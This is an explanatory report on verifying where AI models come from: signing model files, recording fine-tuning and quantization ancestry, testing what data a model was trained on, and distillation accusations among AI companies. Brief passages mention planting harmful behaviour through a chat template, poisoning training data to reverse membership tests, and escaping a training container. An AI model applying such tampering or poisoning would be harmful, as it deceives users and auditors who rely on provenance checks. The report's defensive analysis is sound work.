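Outsiders would have less to infer if makers signed a statement of a model's origin when they released it. In most model signing today, the publisher signs only a list of the files in a release, which lets anyone who receives a copy check that the files haven't changed.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

The main standard for this is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group that works on the security of freely shared software. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced the software in April 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out the file format that June. The publisher carries out the first three steps below, and the user carries out the other two:

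1. Hash every file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer.
2. Write a manifest, a list that pairs each file's name with its hash.
3. Sign the manifest, and save the signature in a separate file together with the certificate or other material that a user needs to check it.
4. Check the signature, and check that it comes from a signer the user accepts.
5. Hash the files on the user's own disk and compare each result with the manifest. If any file differs, reject the model.

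The Coalition for Secure AI, which recommends OMS, advises users to verify the signature right after downloading a model and again just before loading it, because somebody could alter the files in between. OMS keeps the signature in its own file, so publishers don't have to change their model formats. Users who need only some of the files can check just those.

Hashing is the slow part because the program has to read every byte. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing GPT2-XL, which has about 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds, and many current models are far larger. They made the check up to 269 times as fast by moving the work from the ordinary processor to the graphics chips that run the model.

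The signature has to cover the whole bundle because the weights alone do not determine how a model behaves. The tokenizer turns text into numbers, and the weights work properly only with the numbering they were trained on. The chat template wraps each user's message in a fixed pattern of text. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites two papers from this year showing that harmful behaviour can be planted through the template without changing the weights. Signing each file separately would not be enough, because a user could end up with the weights from one release and the configuration from another, each with a valid signature.

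### Signing with a key or with an account

In the older way of signing, the publisher keeps the same private key for years, and anyone who steals it can sign as the publisher until somebody notices.

Sigstore, a free signing service, lets developers sign without keeping a long-lived key. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) explains that a developer logs in with an existing account, such as one from Google or GitHub, and receives a certificate that soon expires. The developer signs with a temporary key, and Sigstore records the signing in a public transparency log. Users can later check the log to confirm that the certificate was valid at the time of signing, and account owners can monitor it for signatures they didn't make. Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures within 13 months of its public release in 2021, presumably nearly all of them on ordinary software rather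 than model weights.

OMS supports both methods. A user who relies on Sigstore tells the checking program which account should have signed and which company should have confirmed the login. The user has to know which account belongs to the maker, because a stranger's account can produce an equally valid signature. Sigstore also shifts the risk of theft from the key to the account, so the publisher depends on the login company's security as well as its own.

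### What happens when someone fine-tunes a signed model?

Suppose Lab A signs and releases a small model, and Firm B fine-tunes it on legal documents. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in Lab A's signed manifest | Hash after Firm B's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 5e1a | 5e1a |
| Tokenizer | 91c7 | 91c7 |
| Weights, part 1 | a07f | 3fd2 |
| Weights, part 2 | c48b | e169 |

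Firm B adjusted all the weights, so the hash of every weight file is different. The configuration and tokenizer still match, but the model as a whole fails the check. Lab A's signature remains valid for Lab A's files and provides no information about Firm B's. The new hashes don't show whether Firm B changed one number or retrained the whole model. Fingerprints, by contrast, can remain detectable after a good deal of further training.

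Firm B can sign a new manifest for its own files, which identifies Firm B as the publisher but does not mention Lab A. To record the ancestry, Firm B has to sign a further statement, for example that it made the model with hash 7b20 by fine-tuning the model with hash 4c93. Each hash would be a single value computed from a whole manifest. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests using such a value to refer to a model in other documents.

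Software developers already have formats for such statements. In-toto, an open framework for recording how people produce software, pairs a subject, identified by its hash, with a claim about it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines one such claim, a record of how the subject was built, with fields for the inputs and settings. OMS writes its manifest as an in-toto statement, so the manifest could also include a parent model's hash. When the Coalition published its advice in September 2025, signed provenance statements were still planned for future versions.

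Naming the parent's hash would be useful because it identifies one exact release, whereas the name "Llama" covers dozens of models. A user can also look for Lab A's own signature on that release. If someone later finds a flaw in Lab A's model, Firm B's customers will know that Firm B's model may have it too. Firm B's signed admission also settles which of the two models came first, which comparing their weights does not.

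However, believing the statement still requires trusting Firm B. If Cursor had released Composer 2's weights with a signed manifest and no mention of Kimi, the release would have passed every check in OMS.

A developer can customise a model without changing its files by training an adapter, a small add-on that works only with a particular base model. Lab A's signature on the base model still verifies, although the combination may behave quite differently. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* therefore advises listing both the base model and the fine-tuning data in the adapter's own record.

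### When outsiders can recompute the derivative

Quantization is one kind of derivation that an outsider might be able to check exactly. It stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model fits on an ordinary computer. Third parties usually do this and publish the result, so the file people run is often not the one the original maker signed. The third party can sign the quantized file, but that signature doesn't show that the file was converted faithfully. To check that, an outsider could repeat the conversion from the signed original and see whether the hashes match.

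Liu and Tsai examined how often this is possible for the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories in August 2026 that use GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. Two had no suitable file. None of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. The one item missing from all of them was a description of the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and settings used to build the conversion program. In 148 cases, the full-precision weights and the calibration data, which guides the rounding, could be obtained, at least in principle.

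The zero reflects record-keeping, and many of the files may well be reproducible. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories, all from a publisher who discloses more than most. Using only the information on each model's page, they matched one. After they added two missing details, the precision used for each part of the model and a compiler setting that affects rounding, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on a standard x86 processor. The compiler setting had no measurable effect on the quality of the one model they tested, but it is not the default, and a proposal to make it the default was still open in September.

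An attempt to recompute one of the conversion's inputs, the calibration statistics, from the same text and model reproduced none of the 186 entries exactly. A publisher who wants others to be able to check a conversion must therefore supply the original statistics file and include its hash in the signed record.

If publishers recorded these details, outsiders could verify a quantized model's parent. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat, and outsiders seldom have the data, so the stated parent of most fine-tuned models will remain unverified.

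### Who could catch a false claim?

In the Coalition for Secure AI's "claimant model," users decide whose signed claims to believe. A claim can be about an AI model's exact files, how it was made, or its properties, such as a test score. Besides the maker, a site that hosts the model or an independent tester can confirm existing claims or add new ones.

Users can withdraw their trust from a dishonest signer only if somebody discovers the false claim, and the chance of that varies a good deal:

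| Claim | Usual claimant | Who relies on it | Who could catch a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| These are the files we released | Maker or publisher | Anyone who loads the model | Anyone with a copy can detect later changes; only insiders can detect a swap before signing |
| We made this model from that parent | Maker of the derivative | Customers, and the parent's owner | Anyone who can compare the two sets of weights |
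| We trained it on this dataset | Maker | Customers, courts and regulators | Mostly insiders |
| It reached this score | Maker or tester | Buyers | Anyone able to repeat the test on the same model |

A company that misreports a test score risks losing trust, because a customer can rerun the test, but a false statement about training data might never be discovered. Signing that statement still has some value, because it leaves a dated document that a court or a former employee could later compare with the company's internal records.

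### Longer records from C2PA and an Internet-Draft

C2PA's guidance takes the standard that camera makers use for photographs and adapts it to models and datasets. It treats a model's inputs as ingredients. A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the new dataset, and the entry for each can include a hash. Model makers can also keep a record for every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) that lists the previous checkpoint and the data used since. Users could then trace two later versions to the checkpoint they share. An image generated by the model can also list the model as an ingredient.

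C2PA provides a fuller history than an OMS manifest, and the Coalition considers it more than a publisher needs just to sign files. The extra detail is its main attraction for provenance. But the signer chooses which ingredients to list, and listing a dataset's hash doesn't prove that the model was trained on it.

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a chain that runs all the way to individual answers. The March version has five records:

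1. Training data: a single root hash, calculated from the hashes of all the documents.
2. Weights: the hash of the finished weights.
3. Quantization, where it applies: hashes of the original model, the quantized model and the conversion program, with the size of the rounding errors in each layer.
4. Deployment: the hash of the weights in service, and the public key for checking their answers.
5. Answer: hashes of the customer's request, the reply and the weights.

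Each record in the chain has a signature and a link to the previous record. An auditor can work back from a model's answer to the training data, checking every signature and link.

The chain would make it difficult to alter a record later without breaking the links, but it would not ensure that the record was true when first written. Sharif's sample record for training data has a field for whether all the documents are licensed, and its value is simply "true". Sharif also acknowledges that anyone who obtained a provider's root key, which authorises all its other keys, could forge the entire chain. Liu and Tsai also found a practical gap in the quantization record. It identifies the conversion program by its hash, but a verifier on another type of machine would not learn from the hash how to build an equivalent program.

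The proposal is an Internet-Draft, not an IETF standard. Internet-Drafts are working documents that anyone may submit and that expire within six months. The first version, dated 31 March 2026, lists its intended status as "Standards Track", which is the author's aim and does not imply approval. According to Liu and Tsai, the second version, dated 26 August, was still an individual submission and was not in any of the IETF's publication streams.

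### How many models are signed?

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs each model after training, optimisation and packaging, just before publication. NVIDIA illustrates the "signed" badge with the page for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The badge confirms which files NVIDIA published, but to know whether those files match what Meta produced, a user has to trust NVIDIA or find a statement from Meta.

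OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a different arrangement, which Google's security team prototyped with Kaggle, a Google site where people share models and datasets. Authors uploaded models as usual, and the site signed them automatically using each author's Kaggle identity, a short-lived certificate and Sigstore's public log. This would spare authors nearly all the work of signing. It also makes Kaggle responsible for confirming each author's identity, and the signature covers whatever was uploaded, regardless of who trained it.

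The best measurement of signing on Hugging Face is now old. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) counted signatures on Hugging Face and three software registries during 2023, among projects with at least five versions.

| Registry | Signed items (%) | Signatures that were valid (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java software) | 97.1 | 72.9 |
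| Docker Hub (packaged applications) | 1.0 | 100 |
| PyPI (Python software) | 0.2 | 48.4 |
| Hugging Face (models) | 0.1 | 23.9 |

On Hugging Face, about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits (saved sets of changes to a repository) were signed, and 296 of those signatures were valid. A signature authenticates only the changes in that commit, and an unsigned commit may come straight after it, so even the 296 valid signatures did not amount to signed models in the OMS sense. Hugging Face does not publish its users' keys, so the researchers could not find out why the other signatures failed.

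There seems to be no newer count for Hugging Face. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59 per cent of 5.87 billion commits in a large archive of software projects. That figure counts signatures whether or not they are valid, and it may have little to do with how people publish models.

Schorlemmer and colleagues' explanation of the differences will probably stay accurate longer than the figures. Of the four registries, only Maven Central required signatures. Famous attacks and new government guidance had no discernible effect on signing rates. If model publishers behave like software publishers, a good free tool such as OMS won't be enough to make signing widespread, and much will depend on whether the large hosting sites make signing automatic or compulsory.

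### Protection against tampering and the question of origin

There is a strong case for signing model weights to detect tampering. Gan and Ghodsi consider an attacker who alters a model on its way to or from a hosting site, on the site itself, or on the user's disk. A signature check detects all of these changes if the publisher signed the right files and the user runs the check. Signing requires little of the publisher, and users don't need to know how the model works.

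A malicious or compromised distributor remains a risk even when a model is signed, although the Coalition for Secure AI describes that risk as "completely eliminated". Many users will never check the signature. Those who do need a trustworthy copy of the publisher's certificate, and NVIDIA tells its users to download it from the same catalogue service that supplies the model. Anyone worried about a break-in at that service would need to confirm the certificate another way.

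The main objection is that a signature certifies a file whose origin nobody has checked. The 2020 SolarWinds attack is a better example of this problem than of leaked signing keys, which the Coalition uses it to illustrate. The intruders altered the company's software before SolarWinds signed it, so customers received a malicious update with a genuine signature. A model is even harder to inspect than ordinary software, so a publisher could sign a tampered or copied model in good faith.

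In a dispute over copying, signatures help only if the copied files are unchanged. If Firm B signs an exact copy of Lab A's model as its own work, both signatures will be valid, but Lab A can use a public log to show that it signed those hashes first. If Firm B trains the copy a little further before signing it, none of the weight files will match, and Lab A will have to compare the weights themselves.

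## Can anyone tell what data a model was trained on?

When a company signs a statement about its training data, usually only its own staff know whether the statement is true. Authors, publishers and rival AI companies have therefore looked for traces of particular data in the models. A model contains no list of its sources, but training on a text makes that text slightly easier for the model to predict.

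### Membership inference and its error rate

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether its training data included a given item. An early study by Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, examined classifiers built with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where being in the data reveals something private. With a language model, the tester usually feeds in a document and measures the probability the model gives to each token. Unusually high probabilities suggest the model was trained on the document.

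However, any model can easily predict some documents, such as a standard software licence, so the tester needs to know how well this model would have predicted the document without training on it. Many researchers tried to avoid this problem by comparing older documents, which were probably in the training data, with newer ones that could not have been. Those two groups also differ in topic and vocabulary, so a method can score well just by recognising the period. *Excess Separability* (2026) reviews this work and concludes that the reported successes resulted largely from how researchers had chosen the two groups. When Duan and colleagues drew both groups from the same collection, the methods did barely better than chance on models with up to 12 billion weights. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that matches the groups on three characteristics, found that the best method reached an AUROC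 of only 0.68, where guessing gives 0.5.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that better methods will not solve the problem. They imagine an author trying to convince a judge that a developer used her work, x. She has to show that her test would rarely accuse a developer who had not used it. That false-positive rate is:

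FPR = Pr(the test reports x as training data, given that the developer trained on the same data without x)

To measure it directly, she would have to train many models on the developer's data minus her own work and count how often the test flagged them. She does not know the rest of the data or the exact training procedure, and could not afford the computing if she did. Trying the test on many other documents is not a substitute, because that measures how often it gives wrong results for one particular model. The judge needs to know how often the test would wrongly detect her work in models trained without it.

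Zhang and colleagues consider three substitutes for the missing models and reject all of them as general proof:

- Documents published after the training data was collected differ from earlier ones in the ways described above.
- Documents from just before and just after the cutoff date are more alike, but this limits the test to a few weeks of material. The developer may also have collected that source years earlier, in which case the test looks for documents that were never there.
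- Unpublished drafts of the same work are usually less polished than the final version. Publication also changes what other people write.

Their example of the effect of publication is Harry Potter. Suppose J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. If a developer removes every page of the books from its training data but keeps the encyclopaedia articles, reviews and fan sites, the resulting model will still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version about Leo Osborne. The test will then falsely indicate that the developer used the books. This error is most likely with famous works, whose owners are also among the most likely to sue.

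### An experiment with the missing model

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) built something close to the comparison that Zhang and colleagues say an outsider lacks. They used OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the model's training data, its code and the order in which the model was trained on the data. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining, replacing a small part of the data with documents of their own. They had sorted these documents into 7,814 pairs of similar length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to choose which document of each pair to include. The institute's released model served as the version that had not been trained on them.

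The main analysis covers 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, with one of each pair inserted once into the training data. Training had a clear effect on average, and in 85.4 per cent of pairs the model's predictions improved more on the inserted document than on its partner. But individual documents varied so much that the effect rarely identified any one of them. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unseen documents, the test caught 3.8 per cent of the inserted ones. A refined statistic raised this to 8.8 per cent, and a separate threshold for each type of document raised it to 31.4 per cent. Short texts, such as posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, account for much of that last figure. For scientific papers it was 12.5 per cent.

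If half the suspected documents were training data, 79 per cent of those flagged by the basic test would be training data. If only one in 500 were, 0.8 per cent of those flagged would be. A negative result is even less informative. A document with an even chance of being in the training data before the test still has a 49 per cent chance if the test does not flag it, so a developer cannot use a negative result to show that it did not train on the document.

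Repetition makes detection much easier. The test detected 6 per cent of scientific papers that appeared once in the training data, 14 per cent of those that appeared twice, 41 per cent at four copies and 79 per cent at eight. Each of the higher repetition levels had only about 100 pairs, so these rates are approximate.

Collections are also much easier to detect than single documents. With 13 matched pairs, a test at the 5 per cent level had an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the developer had used the collection. A tester who had only the version of the model released before this stage of training would need 87 pairs for the same chance.

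The choice of comparison documents matters at least as much as their number. Papers that the team never inserted also became easier for the model to predict, because it had trained on similar papers. That shift (0.042 on the study's scale) was larger than the effect of training on a paper itself (0.023). When the researchers compared 13 uninserted papers with uninserted Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 per cent of trials, an error that adding more papers does not fix.

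These results support Zhang and colleagues' scepticism about accusing a developer of training on a single document, even when the tester has an unusually good comparison model. They are more encouraging about accusations involving collections of documents, provided somebody can supply suitable documents that the developer did not use. However, the model tested was small by current standards, and nobody outside a commercial developer has a twin of that developer's model.

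### Statistical replies and planted evidence

Some recent work replaces the missing models with an explicit statistical assumption. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) selects a set of probable training items while controlling the share of false identifications, rather than judging each item separately. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) splits each document into passages, combines their evidence into one score, and compares that score with those of documents the developer did not use. This gives a valid p-value for each document, a test of the whole collection, and a list of suspected training documents with a limit on the expected share of false positives.

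The guarantee holds only if the comparison documents are exchangeable with the suspect ones, meaning that the two groups have no systematic difference except possible use in training. Zhang and colleagues doubt that an outsider can meet this condition, and one of Niu and colleagues' four case studies illustrates the problem. It treats 105 classic books published by 2021 as probable training data and 60 books from 2023 as unused, so the two groups also differ in age. The two case studies on fine-tuning are sounder because the team trained the models itself and held some records back. The auditor also needs to know already whether a few of the documents were used in training, and Niu and colleagues suggest that the developer might supply that information. The method therefore suits an audit that the developer has agreed to better than a lawsuit that the developer is resisting.

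Even a sound positive result may point to the wrong item. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that tests often flagged close neighbours of the real training items. A test might correctly detect that a model had learned from a group of similar items but fail to identify which ones. An accused company could use this weakness to discredit the auditor in court.

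*What Really is a Member?* (2025) shows that someone who can place text in a model's training data can deliberately reverse a membership test's answer about a different item. A disgruntled author could use this to support a baseless copyright claim. The test assumes that nobody with an interest in the result has influenced the training data, which is hard to guarantee when developers collect text from the open web.

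### Marks chosen at random before publication

An owner who prepares before publishing can avoid the problem of the missing model. A canary string is a distinctive piece of text that an owner inserts into a document in order to look for it later. Suppose a newspaper writes a list of 1,000 random-looking strings, draws one at random and hides it in the code of a web page that carries one of its articles. When a new model comes out, the newspaper measures how well the model predicts each of the 1,000 strings and ranks them. If the developer did not train on that page, the model has no connection with the draw, and the published string is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Then:

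p = k / N

Here k is the published string's rank and N is the number of strings on the list. With 1,000 strings, p = 1/1,000 = 0.001 if the published string ranks first, and p = 20/1,000 = 0.02 if it ranks 20th.

The newspaper does not need to know how the model would have turned out without the article, because the probability comes from the newspaper's own random draw. Kuditipudi and colleagues' test of training order gives exact p-values for the same reason, but its randomness comes from the developer's shuffling of the data.

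The calculation requires a uniform draw made before training, so a court would want evidence of when the newspaper made its list, such as a dated commitment to it. The string must also have no effect on what other people write, which is why Zhang and colleagues recommend meaningless text that only a web crawler is likely to read. Even then, a positive result shows only that the string reached the training data, possibly through someone else's copy of the page.

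Two proposals from 2025 adapt the idea so that the marks don't look like random characters. With *RepoMark*, a programmer produces several versions of each code file that do the same thing, publishes one at random and keeps the others private for later comparison. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* describes a way to mark documents before release and then look for the marks in a fine-tuned model through its API. Both methods limit the rate of false accusations. The second assumes that the developer cleans its data in ordinary ways and doesn't try to defeat the audit, so a negative result may mean only that the marks did not survive. Marking also can't help the owners of works that were released before the technique existed.

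Verbatim recall needs no preparation. If a short prompt leads a model to reproduce a long and distinctive passage, coincidence is not a believable explanation. Zhang and colleagues give a rough bound:

FPR ≲ (number of prompts tried) / (number of plausible continuations)

The prompt "1 2 3 4" has one obvious continuation, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model was trained on that sequence. The opening of a news report could continue in many ways, so a model that reproduces the actual text was probably trained on it. ChatGPT has reproduced part of a *New York Times* article, and the newspaper used evidence of this kind in its lawsuit against OpenAI. A good summary of a book, which some authors have relied on, is much weaker evidence because the model could have learned the plot from Wikipedia. A model's failure to recite a passage doesn't show that the passage was absent from its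 training data, since training on a passage once left only a faint trace in OLMo 2.

### Distillation accusations

An accusation of distillation is also a claim about training data, because it says that one model was trained on another's outputs. Distillation is common and often legitimate. Companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) separates authorised uses from adversarial ones. In the recent disputes, American companies say Chinese competitors trained on their models' outputs without permission.

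In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of running more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

| Company | Exchanges | How Anthropic linked the traffic to the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
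| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure, with timing that matched the company's public product roadmap |

The accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, so the volume on any one account would not prove much. Anthropic relies on signs of coordination, such as shared payment methods, synchronised traffic and near-identical prompts arriving tens of thousands of times. The prompts also suggest a purpose. Some asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed, which produces useful training data for a reasoning model.

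If Anthropic describes its logs accurately, they are good evidence that somebody sent these queries, and the metadata is good evidence of who it was. But a provider can't tell from its logs whether the recipient trained on an answer, used it to test a model, or threw it away. Anthropic reports that some prompts had Claude grade answers, which would affect another model less directly than copying Claude's own text. Anthropic's evidence about training is strongest for MiniMax. It detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and says that when a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

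Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its account contains one approximate example of a prompt and none of the logs. Identifying the customer is also difficult because Chinese users reach American models through resellers called transfer stations. Lawfare reports that students, professors, software developers and hobbyists also buy access this way. A large number of queries from a transfer station therefore does not show that an AI company sent them, so the metadata about named staff is an important part of Anthropic's case.

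In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The administration said that Fable's outputs had gone into Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026). Researchers quickly pointed to the lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). China rejected the accusation and said its AI sector had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*).

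Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied by pointing to the release dates, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Fable came out on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July. Xia joked that if the charge were true, Moonshot had set a world record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days. This was one employee's post, not a company statement. The dates are good evidence against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's outputs, since pretraining a large model takes far longer than two weeks, but they don't rule out a late round of fine-tuning on Fable's answers, which could fit into that time.

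The American government repeated the charge in a joint advisory from the FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies released it on 8 September as AA26-251A, according to a notice from WaterISAC (2026). The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and goes further than Anthropic had by linking particular sources to particular models. For example, it states that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3.

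The entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot list the source models and the skills extracted from them, but include no logs, samples or test results that a reader could check. The advisory dates DeepSeek's R1 to early 2025, yet lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. Later updates to R1 or V3 might explain this, although the entry does not distinguish between versions. Moonshot's list of 18 sources includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download, and counts one Google image model twice, once under its nickname, Nano Banana. The agencies may have good intelligence that they cannot publish, and a careless list does not make the accusation false. But the advisory is better evidence of what the government believes than of how Moonshot trained Kimi K3.

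CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and publishers over their own training data. Those plaintiffs have a similar difficulty, because they must show what went into a model they did not train.

Better evidence would have to come from the accused model or from its maker's records. A statistical watermark is more promising than comparing the two models' weights or behaviour, which would not settle the question. As the provider's model writes, a secret key randomly divides its vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model slightly favours the green ones. A second model trained on that text picks up some of the preference. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected this with high confidence when as little as 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked. Because the key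 is random, the false-positive rate can be calculated, as it can with canary strings.

A positive result would show that the provider's text had reached the second model's training data, but the text might have come from public web pages where other customers had posted it. Logs would help to rule that out, so the two kinds of evidence would be much stronger together. The advisory recommends altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training, but this would not necessarily give the provider any proof.

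### Committing to a dataset before training

A developer could prevent some of these disputes by making a cryptographic commitment to its dataset before training. It would hash each document together with a random number, combine the hashes into a single root, as a transparency log does, and publish the signed, dated root. To show a regulator that a licensed article was in the committed dataset, the developer would reveal the article, its random number and some of the other hashes, about 30 for a dataset of a billion documents. The rest of the data would stay secret.

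The root proves what was on the list at a certain date. It has no connection yet with any model, which leaves two gaps.

A developer could commit to a fully licensed dataset by publishing its root, then train on something else. To show that it didn't, the developer needs evidence that the training run that produced the weights took the committed documents as input. Replaying parts of the run, which the next section covers, is one way to provide that evidence.

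The developer may also have used other data. A company could train on every document it committed to and add a million pirated books. A regulator who found all the expected documents would learn nothing about the additions. Testing for particular books would not rule out additions either, because people can test only for works they think to check, and most tests would miss a book that appeared only once in the training data. To show that the developer used no other data, the evidence has to account for the entire training run.

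It is much harder to prove that data was not used than that it was, because one canary string or one recited page can establish use, whereas a denial covers every document the developer might have had. Even proving the narrower claim that a novel was not on the committed list takes work. The tree provides a short proof that a document is present but no equally short proof that one is absent, so the developer would normally have to open the whole list to an inspector, whose search would find only exact copies. A translation, a review that quotes three pages, or a copy with different line breaks would each have a different hash. The parties would first have to agree on whether "not trained on the novel" means leaving out the publisher's file, every copy of the text, or everything derived from it.

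### AIBoMGen and controlled training

One way to close both gaps is for somebody other than the developer to run the training. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, describe a prototype that does this and issues a signed AI bill of materials, an inventory of what went into a model. Their platform acts as a neutral observer:

1. The developer uploads a dataset, a model to train and the settings, and cannot run any code of its own.
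2. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, using a fixed procedure.
3. It hashes the inputs and outputs, including the dataset, the finished model and the performance figures, and records the software environment.
4. It signs an in-toto record of the run and the bill of materials.
5. Anyone with the record can ask the platform to check the signature, and can submit a file to see whether its hash matches.

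Unlike someone who documents a model afterwards, the signer observes the training. The platform trains on the same files that it hashes, which addresses the first gap. The developer cannot add data during the run, which addresses most of the second. Making the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

Those training times also show how far the prototype is from being able to train a commercial language model. It ran on one computer with a consumer graphics card, and it supports only classification and regression on tables and images, using Google's TensorFlow software. Vandendriessche and colleagues present it as a reference design that is not ready for production. Its guarantees come from banning the developer's own code, which would also be the main objection at a company whose engineers constantly rewrite their training software.

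Users of the record must trust whoever runs the platform, and the team suggests that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. The prototype signs everything with a single key, so anyone who stole it could sign false records. A developer who broke out of the container could interfere with the training. The team proposes safer key storage and stronger isolation. It sees secure enclaves as a later addition that might let developers run more of their own code.

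The second gap also reopens if the developer uploads a model that has already had some training. The platform records that model's hash but has no record of its earlier training, which could have included pirated books or another company's answers. Linking the records of successive models into a full history is still future work. A complete history would have to begin with random weights, and every later stage would have to run on a platform that users trusted.

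### False and mistaken labels

Even a record that identified exactly the data that went into a model could describe that data wrongly. Vandendriessche and colleagues mention LAION-5B, a very large public collection of images in which investigators at Stanford University found child sexual abuse material. A developer could have recorded the correct hash of that dataset, and the hash would not have revealed the problem. AIBoMGen has the same limitation. It checks that a dataset is in the right format, so a poisoned or biased dataset in that format will pass.

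Licence labels are especially easy to get wrong. Someone may upload a copyrighted novel to a website and mark it as free to reuse. A developer that collects the novel in good faith will copy the mistake into its records and sign them. A dishonest developer could buy a rival model's answers from a reseller and label them as synthetic data produced in-house.

Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a bill of materials could record consent and licensing in "explicit, verifiable fields". A user can verify that nobody has changed such a field since the platform signed it, but not that the copyright owner consented. The training data descriptions that some laws require have the same weakness. A licence statement signed by the copyright owner and tied to the document's hash would be better evidence than the developer's own label, but the user would still need some reason to believe that the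 signer owned the work.

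## Can a training run be proved by replaying parts of it?

A signed list of training documents is evidence about a model only if something connects the list to the model's weights. Training consists of many small steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of examples, measures how badly the model predicts them (the loss), and moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Anyone who has the weights from before a step, the batch and the settings can repeat the step and should get the same weights the developer got. A developer who saves enough intermediate results can therefore let someone else repeat part of the training.

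### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, built a protocol on this idea. They had two users in mind: an owner who wants to show that a stolen model is theirs, and a company that sends training work to machines it does not trust. The prover carries out the first three steps, and the verifier the rest:

1. Save a checkpoint of the weights every k steps.
2. Record which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move.
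3. Encrypt this training transcript for the verifier, sign it and publish it with a date.
4. Check where the starting weights came from.
5. Choose some segments of the run. For each one, load the checkpoint at its start and repeat the k steps with the recorded data.
6. Compare the result with the checkpoint that the prover reported for the end of the segment.

The verifier accepts a segment if:

d(W′, W) ≤ δ

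Here W′ is the set of weights the verifier computed, W is the set the prover reported, d measures the distance between them, and δ is the tolerance.

The fourth step matters most for ancestry. A prover who claims to have trained from scratch must produce starting weights that look like random draws. On average, the statistical test for this rejected the weights of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, after seven training steps. A prover who started from someone else's model must also supply a proof for that model, and so on back to random starting weights. Under this rule, Cursor could not have completed a proof for Composer 2 without a transcript from Moonshot.

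### Why an honest replay doesn't match exactly

The protocol needs a tolerance because computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which numbers are added. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a common 16-bit number format. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,504, because the format cannot represent −65,503, and adding 65,504 then gives 0. Graphics chips add many numbers in parallel, and different chips group them differently. One short multiplication came out as 0 on NVIDIA's L40S chip and as 0.0020 on its A100.

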